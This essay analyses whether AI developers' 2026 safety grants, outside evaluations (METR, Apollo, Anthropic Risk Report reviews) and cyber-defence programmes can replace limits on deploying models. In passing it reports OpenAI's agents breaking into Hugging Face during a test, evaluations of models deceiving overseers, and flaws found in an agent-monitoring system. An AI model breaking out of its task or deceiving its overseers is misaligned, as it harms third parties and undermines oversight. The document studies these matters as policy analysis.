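The AI Safety Fund spent its money slowly. By August 2026, nearly three years after its launch, it had completed only two rounds of grants and still had money left. The second round gave more than $5 million to eleven projects, chosen from over 100 proposals. About seven of the project titles listed in Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describe ways to measure a danger or find a weakness. Fewer describe tools that could reduce risk more directly, such as Apollo Research's monitors for deceptive behaviour in AI agents and a Caltech system for detecting biological threats.

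In 2023 the four companies promised the White House that they would make it easier for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities in their systems, and they called this fund an important part of keeping that promise. Counting the fund was fair, since the promise was to help outside researchers. The promise did not affect whether any of the companies could release a model.

The Alignment Project is larger, at £27 million. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contributed, but the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives a separate figure only for OpenAI. In it, OpenAI vice president Mia Glaese describes the contribution as complementing the company's internal alignment work. OpenAI did not connect the money to a decision to release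 or withhold a model.

The $7.5 million grant was small for a company of OpenAI's size. If OpenAI earned $35 billion in 2026, it earned the amount of the grant in less than two hours, on average.

#### The OpenAI Foundation

The nonprofit that controls OpenAI has far more money than either fund. Its interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Until recently it gave little away. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the nonprofit's yearly expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI moved its main work into a for-profit company.

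In 2024 the nonprofit granted $7.6 million. About a quarter of this went to two safety research grants, $1 million for the AI Safety Fund and $950,000 for alignment research at the University of California, Berkeley, as Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports. In 2025 its grants rose to about $41 million, but $40.5 million of that went to 208 community organisations, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. That left at most about $1 million for everything else.

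The foundation promised in March 2026 to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. By early December it had approved grants of that amount and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a brief news report. So far the foundation has kept this promise much better than OpenAI kept its Superalignment pledge, although $1 billion is only about 0.6 percent of what the foundation's interests were worth.

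Much of the money is for other purposes. The pledge covers medical research, jobs and the economy as well as "AI resilience", and Observer says the resilience programme includes protection for young users and preparation for biological threats as well as safer models. In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation listed no separate budget for resilience on its website, and TMTPost's figures do not break down the total by subject. A developer that wanted to cite this spending in place of a safeguard would first have to identify how much of it addressed the danger the safeguard was meant to reduce. The foundation presents the grants as part of its charitable mission and attaches no condition about releasing models.

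#### After the incidents of July 2026

OpenAI pledged another $1 billion in early September, as it launched Astra, then its most advanced model. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes the pledge as an offer of AI tools, training and technical help for operators of essential services in the United States. The company had been under scrutiny since its own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July. The sum is nearly 3 percent of OpenAI's implied revenue for the year, but it pays for defence against cyber attacks, not research into safer models. Much of it may also consist of OpenAI's own products, which could cost the company far less than their list price.

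This pledge comes closest in timing to a substitute, because OpenAI announced it alongside a release that worried people. The Straits Times does not report that OpenAI was obliged to delay the release and offered the money instead, though a sceptic could reasonably see the pledge as an attempt to make the release more acceptable. In October, Anthropic promised a 5 percent stake to a public benefit fund, with no stated connection to a release.

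The companies made these payments alongside their ordinary releases, and no developer claimed that a payment excused it from a promise to hold a model back, so none of the payments was a true substitute for limiting deployment. They show how reliably developers pay and how long research takes, but they can't show whether the public would be safer if developers could pay for research instead of delaying a release.

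### Who controls the research

A developer that pays for research has an interest in what the researchers find. The April company would welcome a cheaper filter, but probably not a paper showing that no filter of that kind can stop a patient attacker, especially if the paper appeared while the model was on sale. If the company chose the topics and could block publication, it could fund work on the filter without risking such a paper.

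Independent funds make it harder for companies to influence which research their money supports. OpenAI says its money did not influence how the Alignment Project selected research. The project's advisory board includes several academics, the chief executive of Redwood Research and a scientist from Google DeepMind, so it can draw on industry knowledge without having an industry majority.

OpenAI also argues for independence on scientific grounds, since outside researchers can test assumptions that companies share. If every developer relies on the same approach to alignment and that approach fails for more capable models, research that started from different premises becomes much more valuable. OpenAI thinks companies have no particular advantage over outsiders in many kinds of theoretical work.

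Developers still have some good reasons to steer research. They know which weaknesses their models have, and outsiders without that knowledge may spend a year on a problem the company has already solved. OpenAI argues that much alignment and safety work has to be closely integrated with building and deploying models. Publication can also be dangerous, since a paper explaining exactly how to get past the April filter would help attackers until the company fixed the filter.

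A research fund can also lose its independence after developers have paid into it. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, first administered the AI Safety Fund, with advice from a committee of independent experts, company experts and people with grantmaking experience. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum took over. The Forum is an industry body, and it now manages money that its founding members gave for independent research. It may do this well, but critics of those companies have more reason to hesitate before applying for grants.

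Plans for public research funding can also change. In February 2026 the UK government expected the Alignment Project to open a second round that summer. By August, the UK AI Security Institute had told applicants in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely to run in 2026, though it still expected to offer other academic grants. A developer that had promised to fund the second round would have had to find another recipient and wait through another selection process.

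The April company could reasonably let an independent panel choose the projects while remaining responsible for access itself. It could agree in advance to let the chosen researchers attack its filter and publish their findings after a fixed period for repairs, perhaps 90 days. The company then couldn't block the publication of an embarrassing result.

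## Paying for outside evaluation

Outside testers can work much faster than researchers on a grant. If the April company hired a team in March, the team could report on the model before its release. But an evaluation lowers risk only if its findings can change somebody's decision.

### What a bad result can change

Suppose a new model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model causes $1 billion of harm. Releasing the model untested then causes expected harm of $100 million. Outside testers have an 80 percent chance of finding the danger if it exists, and for simplicity they never raise a false alarm. If *c* is the probability that a bad finding stops the release, testing avoids harm of

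0.1 × 0.8 × *c* × $1 billion

A developer that always stops after a bad finding has a *c* of 1 and avoids $80 million of harm. One that stops a quarter of the time avoids $20 million, and one that will release the model regardless of the findings avoids none, however much it pays the testers.

Testing reduces the public's exposure to dangerous models only if the developer acts on bad results, and a clean result can obscure this. After a clean test, the chance that a model is dangerous falls from 10 percent to about 2 percent, and the developer can truthfully say so, but the test did not change the model. If 10 out of 100 such models are dangerous, a developer that releases all 100 regardless of the results exposes the public to all 10, while a developer that stops every model with a bad result exposes the public to 2.

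Evaluation therefore can't replace a developer's willingness to limit deployment, because it helps only if the developer holds back the models that fail. But it does let the developer delay fewer models. A developer that held back all 100 models for extra work would delay 90 harmless ones. With testing, it would delay only 8 models but would release 2 dangerous ones. That could be worthwhile for a developer that doesn't know whether its model is dangerous.

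The April company already knows that its filter can be beaten, because its own testers have got past it, and it proposes to release the model anyway. An outside team would probably confirm the failure, but the company has already shown that this finding won't stop it, so *c* is close to zero. Its $50 million would pay for a more precise measurement of the weakness.

Defenders of outside evaluation can reply that a finding may reduce harm even if the release goes ahead. The developer might fix the flaw a month later, bad publicity might make it more careful next time, or legislators might write better rules. If such responses remove a share *g* of the harm whenever a bad finding fails to stop the release, testing avoids

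0.1 × 0.8 × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *g*] × $1 billion

If *c* is zero and *g* is 0.3, the result is $24 million, so an evaluator with no influence over the release can still do some good.

There are examples of these responses. METR has published its recommendations on OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, together with OpenAI's follow-up. In August 2026 METR published an investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and five weeks later METR's president gave written testimony on the incident to the US Senate. But such responses come only after release, so *g* may be very small for a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

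### What outside evaluators are allowed to do

| Arrangement | What outsiders examine | What they can do about a bad finding |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | A model that is nearly ready for customers | Tell the developer, and sometimes publish a summary |
| Review of a risk report | The developer's evidence and reasoning | Publish disagreements and recommendations |
| Embedded evaluation | Training, monitoring, incidents and safety practices | Tell the developer and publish, within agreed limits |
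| Statutory audit, as in Illinois from 2028 | Whether the developer follows its own framework | Report failures to comply |

Pre-release testing is the oldest of these. OpenAI has given outsiders early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside laboratories tested, among other things, whether the model could deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work or carry out cyber attacks. OpenAI describes these tests as a supplement to those it runs under its own framework.

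Governments also test models. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release. The institute's role is to test the models and offer feedback (SC Media, *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*). These agreements are voluntary (OpenAI, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025).

The early arrangements with private evaluators were even looser. In a statement reproduced in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as piloting "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures" and said it did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments on access.

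A case from June 2026 shows the difference between testing a model and controlling its release. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and published a summary on 26 June, but it could only advise. That week, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet because of cyber risks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer. The government therefore had a *c* well above zero, though Transformer points out that it had no defined standard for how safe a model had to be.

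### Reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's policy sets out who may review its Risk Reports. Reviewers must know how tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead, and must have reasons to be candid. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic consults its board on the choice of reviewer, which the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve.

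Anthropic must send the reviewer an almost entirely unredacted copy of the report within a week of sending it to the board and the trust. It asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewer assesses whether the evidence is sufficient and the reasoning sound, recommends ways to reduce risk, and judges whether Anthropic had good reason to remove the passages missing from the public version. The reviewer must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what it likes, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

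These are good rules, but they rarely oblige Anthropic to do anything. A review is required only if the trust requests one, or if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that an outside safety researcher could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer don't have to wait for the reviewer before deciding on deployment. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and may require this later.

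Outside reviews have nevertheless appeared regularly. METR lists five.

| What METR reviewed | Date of METR's review |
|---|---|
| Pilot report on sabotage by AI, summer 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 March 2026 |
| February 2026 Risk Report, section on automated research | 8 May 2026 |
| August 2026 Risk Report, section on misalignment | 20 October 2026 |
| August 2026 Risk Report, section on automated research | 5 November 2026 |

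The last three reviews appeared at least 50 days after the month of the report they covered. METR may still have met the 30-day target, which runs from the day the reviewer receives the report. But a company that releases a new model every couple of months could have replaced the model before the public read the review.

The reviews draw on much more information than an outsider could get from the published reports. For the 2025 pilot, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied heavily on evidence the public could not see, including a survey of how Anthropic's staff used its models. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

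One of METR's findings has come close to testing whether an outside evaluation can change what Anthropic does. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at the company. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that by her reading Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

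Crossing that threshold would make a model highly capable under Anthropic's policy. Anthropic would then have to get an outside review if it had heavily redacted the Risk Report, and the promises to delay could apply if it was in the lead. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. But Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so Cotra's reading has no effect under the policy unless the company agrees. Anthropic's six-week training delay came later, but Amodei's stated reasons make it weak evidence that METR's finding changed the company's plans.

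### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes evaluators with offices, badges and company laptops. Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's essay saying their job would include checking whether the company kept its safety commitments, reporting incidents and assessing how it trained its models. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the idea. Altman called it a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same.

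#### What Anthropic did

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. In October it announced a closer arrangement with METR. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

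Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly criticise the redactions as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. These terms were hard to get. Anthropic and OpenAI had both earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV.

Anthropic's other outside evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, published a pilot review of the Risk Report that preceded August's. It is now reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, but needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review.

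#### What OpenAI did

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms.

| Evaluator | What it will assess | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can't publish what staff say in discussions unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
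| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | The scope is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

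Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first engagement lasts six weeks, so neither could finish by early December. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. These are reasonable protections for a first attempt.

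The agreements give less access than Altman promised. As thezvi points out, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, can speak only to some employees, and won't check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, a main purpose of the original proposal. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which sets a lower standard. thezvi still welcomes the work and hopes it will lead to fuller access.

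By December, both companies had signed contracts and given some outsiders access. Anthropic had come much closer to meeting its pledge. The terms that NDTV and thezvi report don't give evaluators the power to stop a release at either company.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks and can order a bank to change its conduct. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

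Better access mainly improves the chance of finding a danger. In the earlier example, suppose embedding raised that chance from 80 to 95 percent. If the developer stops a release in response to a quarter of bad findings, the harm avoided would rise from $20 million to $23.75 million. If the developer were instead persuaded to stop in response to half of them, the harm avoided would rise to $40 million, even with the chance of finding the danger still at 80 percent.

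### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The three say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report carried by KJZZ. OpenAI denies this and says they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information.

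Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, wrote that the only reason a manager gave for firing him was the way he had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

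OpenAI's research leaders responded that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. In the statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they said that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it forgives good-faith mistakes. They did not say what the breach was, explaining that they generally keep employment matters private. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

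The two accounts can't both be fully right, and the public evidence isn't enough to show which is wrong. A company can properly dismiss staff who leak secrets, but it could also use a vague rule about secrets to get rid of critics. Either way, employees who don't know what they may share have reason to say less to evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports Balesni's account of former colleagues who feared that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If such fear cut the chance of finding a danger from 80 to 40 percent, testing would prevent half as much harm.

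The researchers worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from METR, but it did not. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. In November, OpenAI signed with four evaluators, including METR.

### When the evaluated company pays

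An evaluator that depends on fees from developers has a reason to please them. It could do so without falsifying anything, by running fewer of the tests most likely to embarrass a client or by describing a worrying result in milder words.

METR avoids this problem by not accepting funding from AI companies. It is funded by donations from foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It also can't accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. It used to be less strict. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in an earlier post, *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, that it would take donations from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

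METR's *Featured Research* states that METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments. METR does use large amounts of free computing credit from the companies. This makes it somewhat dependent on them, although losing the credits would matter less than losing access to the models.

Gyges argues that METR still isn't independent in the way the law requires of a financial auditor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. These ties are hard to avoid in a small field, because the people best able to evaluate a frontier model often used to work with the people who built it. Barnes, for example, came from OpenAI and DeepMind.

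So the April company couldn't pay METR. METR doesn't seem short of money either, having raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, Barnes says METR has struggled to hire enough researchers. The company could offer METR access to its model and staff, which would cost little money, but the company would give up some control.

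Other evaluators do take payment. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic for survival, but it could lose valuable business by publishing a damaging report. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would also struggle to meet Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rule for Risk Report reviewers.

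### An experiment with pollution auditors

Economists have measured what happens when a company pays its own auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, some factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on 473 of these factories with the regulator's cooperation (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

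About half the plants kept the usual system, in which each plant chose and paid its auditor. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent a second team to repeat a random sample of the measurements, a procedure called back-checking. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59 percent. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants audited this way then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The worst polluters made the largest cuts.

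If AI evaluators were as unreliable as the ordinary auditors in Gujarat, they would report only about 12 percent of dangerous models, since 7 is about 12 percent of 59. Even with a *c* of 1, testing would then avoid about $12 million of harm in the earlier example, compared with $80 million for honest testers who find 80 percent of dangers. There is no evidence that AI evaluators are nearly this unreliable, but Gujarat's auditors were also qualified professionals. Some worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one. Changing how evaluators are paid may therefore improve reporting more than choosing reputable ones.

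Governments could adapt the scheme for AI. Each developer would pay a levy into a fund run by a public body, which would choose the evaluator and pay a second team to repeat some of the tests. METR already accepts money from public bodies, so it might be able to take part. Assigning evaluators at random would be harder, because only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model and each has its own specialities. The researchers changed several things at once, so their main comparison can't show how much of the improvement a fund would achieve without random assignment and repeat tests.

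AI evaluators would also remain more dependent on the companies than Gujarat's auditors were. An auditor can measure a chimney's emissions with a probe, and a second auditor can check the reading the next day. An evaluator looking for signs that a model deceives its developers needs records that only the developers hold, and two competent teams may disagree about how to interpret them.

Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator could act on them by fining a plant, cutting off its water or electricity, or closing it. The heaviest polluters reduced pollution the most, and they were also the most likely to face these penalties. Paying AI evaluators from a central fund could make their findings more honest, but if developers could still ignore them, the fund would do little to keep a dangerous model off the market.

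## Strengthening defences outside the company

A developer can also make attacks harder to carry out or easier to survive. Engineers can fix the software flaws that hackers would exploit. Health agencies can detect outbreaks sooner and stock drugs and vaccines. These measures protect people even if an attacker already has the developer's model or uses a rival's.

Cyber defence offers the best evidence on whether strengthening outside defences could replace a limit on deployment, because Anthropic and OpenAI both tried it on a large scale in 2026.

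### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how it instead gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could search for flaws and fix them. It also promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

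The model soon found old and serious flaws. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. OpenBSD's maintainers have fixed the flaw.

Anthropic reported that by 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Some partners and testers quickly repaired the flaws they found. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser. Open-source projects were much slower. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had repaired 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

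Anthropic pointed out that many of the reports were recent and that it had probably missed some repairs, but it also acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system. Its spending did not match this problem well. The credits, which mainly made flaws cheaper to find, were worth up to 25 times as much as the donations, which could help maintainers deal with those flaws.

### The defensive head start

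Anthropic describes Glasswing as giving defenders a head start. In the strictest version of this idea, only defenders can use a dangerous capability at first, and the developer widens the release once defenders have fixed enough of the flaws the model can find. The developer still limits deployment, but the protection can outlast the limit because attackers can't exploit flaws that defenders have already fixed.

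Suppose widely used software contains 2,000 serious flaws that a new model could find, and defenders get the model twelve weeks before everyone else. The table compares three programmes using invented numbers.

| Weekly rate | Found after 12 weeks | Repaired after 12 weeks | Still open at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 found, 20 repaired | 960 | 240 | 1,760 |
| 160 found, 20 repaired | 1,920 | 240 | 1,760 |
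| 80 found, 40 repaired | 960 | 480 | 1,520 |

Doubling the rate of discovery makes for a much more impressive announcement but leaves attackers just as many flaws to exploit. It may make things worse, because defenders would then hold a list of 1,680 known but unrepaired flaws instead of 720, and anyone who stole the list could use it without the model. Doubling the rate of repair leaves attackers 240 fewer flaws and halves the time needed to repair 90 percent of them all, from 90 weeks to 45.

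A repair protects only the people who install it. If 70 percent of computers have installed each of the first programme's 240 repairs, a computer that runs all of this software still has 1,832 of the flaws on average.

Anthropic's public dashboard of open-source flaws shows a similar pattern. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records its totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

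| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws repaired | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws that maintainers had repaired doubled, but the number of unrepaired flaws tripled. Maintainers repaired about 23 flaws a week over this period, and at that rate the remaining 4,458 would take almost four years. The true backlog is probably smaller, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some describe flaws that don't exist, and maintainers may have made repairs that Anthropic missed. Comparing the two dates is also imprecise because Anthropic removed duplicates from its totals in November (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

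The dashboard also lists 37,966 candidate flaws, of which maintainers have repaired less than 2 percent. Anthropic treats repairs as a more reliable measure of impact than confirmed finds, though a slow one. It also warns that users may not have installed the repairs. The count of repairs may overstate the programme's impact, because the security firm VulnCheck found several cases where the repair seemed to predate Anthropic's report.

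In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't explain. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, since publishing them would help attackers, but that reason doesn't apply once users have installed the fixes.

#### How many repairs are enough

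It is hard to say when defenders have repaired enough flaws for a developer to widen its release, because an attacker may need only one that remains. If a hospital's software contained ten of the original flaws and defenders repaired a random 90 percent of all flaws, the software would still have about a 65 percent chance of containing at least one.

But a single repair can sometimes stop several attackers. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff found a flaw in Firefox during safety tests, and that Mozilla repaired it two days before a hacking competition in Berlin. Five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox withdrew, which OpenAI attributes to the repair, and nobody broke into the browser at the competition. Defenders should therefore start with the flaws that attackers are likely to find themselves.

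### Daybreak and the release of Astra

OpenAI criticised both unrestricted release and schemes that confine advanced cyber capabilities to a few selected organisations. Through its own programme, Daybreak, it gives more defenders access but checks who they are. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* calls the programme a more open but "still carefully gated" alternative to Anthropic's approach. By September, OpenAI had approved about 2,000 organisations and workspaces.

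In August OpenAI divided access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives defenders OpenAI's general models without some of the filters that block security work. Daybreak Red gives them models trained specifically for hacking tasks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports each model's completion rate on a set of advanced requests, such as getting around a login. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent, the same model under Daybreak Blue 2 percent, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, available under Daybreak Red, 95 percent.

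Giving defenders a model like this is also deployment, and OpenAI acknowledges that reducing safeguards brings risks of misuse and of unwanted behaviour by the model. It therefore verifies users' identities, monitors their use and requires them to have authorisation for their work. From September it also required individual account holders to log in with a hardware key, a physical device that makes accounts harder to steal.

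Daybreak also covers repairs. Under Patch the Planet, which OpenAI launched in June with the security firm Trail of Bits, engineers check each finding before it reaches a maintainer and help write the repair. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) lists hundreds of bugs, 64 proposed code changes and 51 reported issues across 19 projects in the first week. The number of code changes is the most useful figure, since each change gives a maintainer something to review and install.

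#### A release in stages

OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was much more dangerous. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It paused any internal work on the model that was not done under stricter security controls, and on 1 September it confirmed the rating. It had also delayed parts of the release while it strengthened its safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

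The release began on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of Daybreak organisations got the model first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were due to follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers and planned to extend them to Daybreak Blue later. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* adds that the public version could review code for flaws but blocked requests to build working attacks.

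Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes the first stage as a chance for businesses to address vulnerabilities. That stage lasted only a few days, which is too short to address many of them if serious flaws take two weeks to repair, as they did under Glasswing. The restriction on building attacks continued after that stage, so it protected the public for longer.

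According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*, the $1 billion that OpenAI pledged to defenders at the launch is credit for its own products, and OpenAI wants the credit used within six months. Defenders who spend it on finding flaws may not repair many of them.

#### Help alongside limits

Both companies offered defensive help in addition to limiting deployment. Anthropic supplied the credits while keeping Mythos Preview from the general public, and OpenAI delayed Astra and restricted its cyber functions. Anthropic's help would have been a substitute for limiting deployment if the company had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April and cited the $100 million as its reason for not waiting.

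Neither company made wider release depend on a specific number of repairs. In May Anthropic said that no developer, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models, and that it would make the models generally available once it had built better safeguards. In October it opened advanced cyber access to more security professionals through a programme with three levels of vetting. OpenAI released Astra because it judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It called helping defenders a "central pillar" of its approach to safety, but didn't claim that this help allowed weaker safeguards.

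### Biological defence

The company with the April model would find it harder to give defenders a useful head start. A maintainer can see what to fix from a report of a software flaw, but health agencies that know a model can help someone make a pathogen still don't know how to stop an outbreak. Biological countermeasures also take longer than software fixes. Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine in December 2020, almost eleven months after Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus, and that was exceptionally fast. Factories then had to make doses for each person, while a software repair costs almost nothing to copy.

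Better detection could help sooner. A developer could pay for laboratories that look for new diseases in sewage. If infections double every four days, detecting an outbreak twelve days earlier lets officials act when there are only an eighth as many cases. But if officials waited for hospital cases to confirm the outbreak before acting, earlier detection might save no time. Governments also approve vaccines, buy stockpiles and decide whether to close borders or schools, so the benefit of the developer's money depends largely on what governments do.

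These defences also lack a simple measure comparable to a count of repairs. A government can count 10 million doses in a warehouse, but they may be useless against the disease an attacker chooses. If a detection network runs for years without an attack, it may have deterred attackers, or nobody may have tried.

The OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion pledge is the clearest recent commitment to spend in this area. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026), one of its aims is to protect society from AI risks "such as biological threats". The published totals don't show how much went to biological defence.

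Screening DNA orders is the most promising exception, because a supplier that adopts it can start refusing dangerous orders at once. The company could pay for the software, but unless governments make screening compulsory, an attacker could still order from a supplier that doesn't screen.

### When defence could replace a limit

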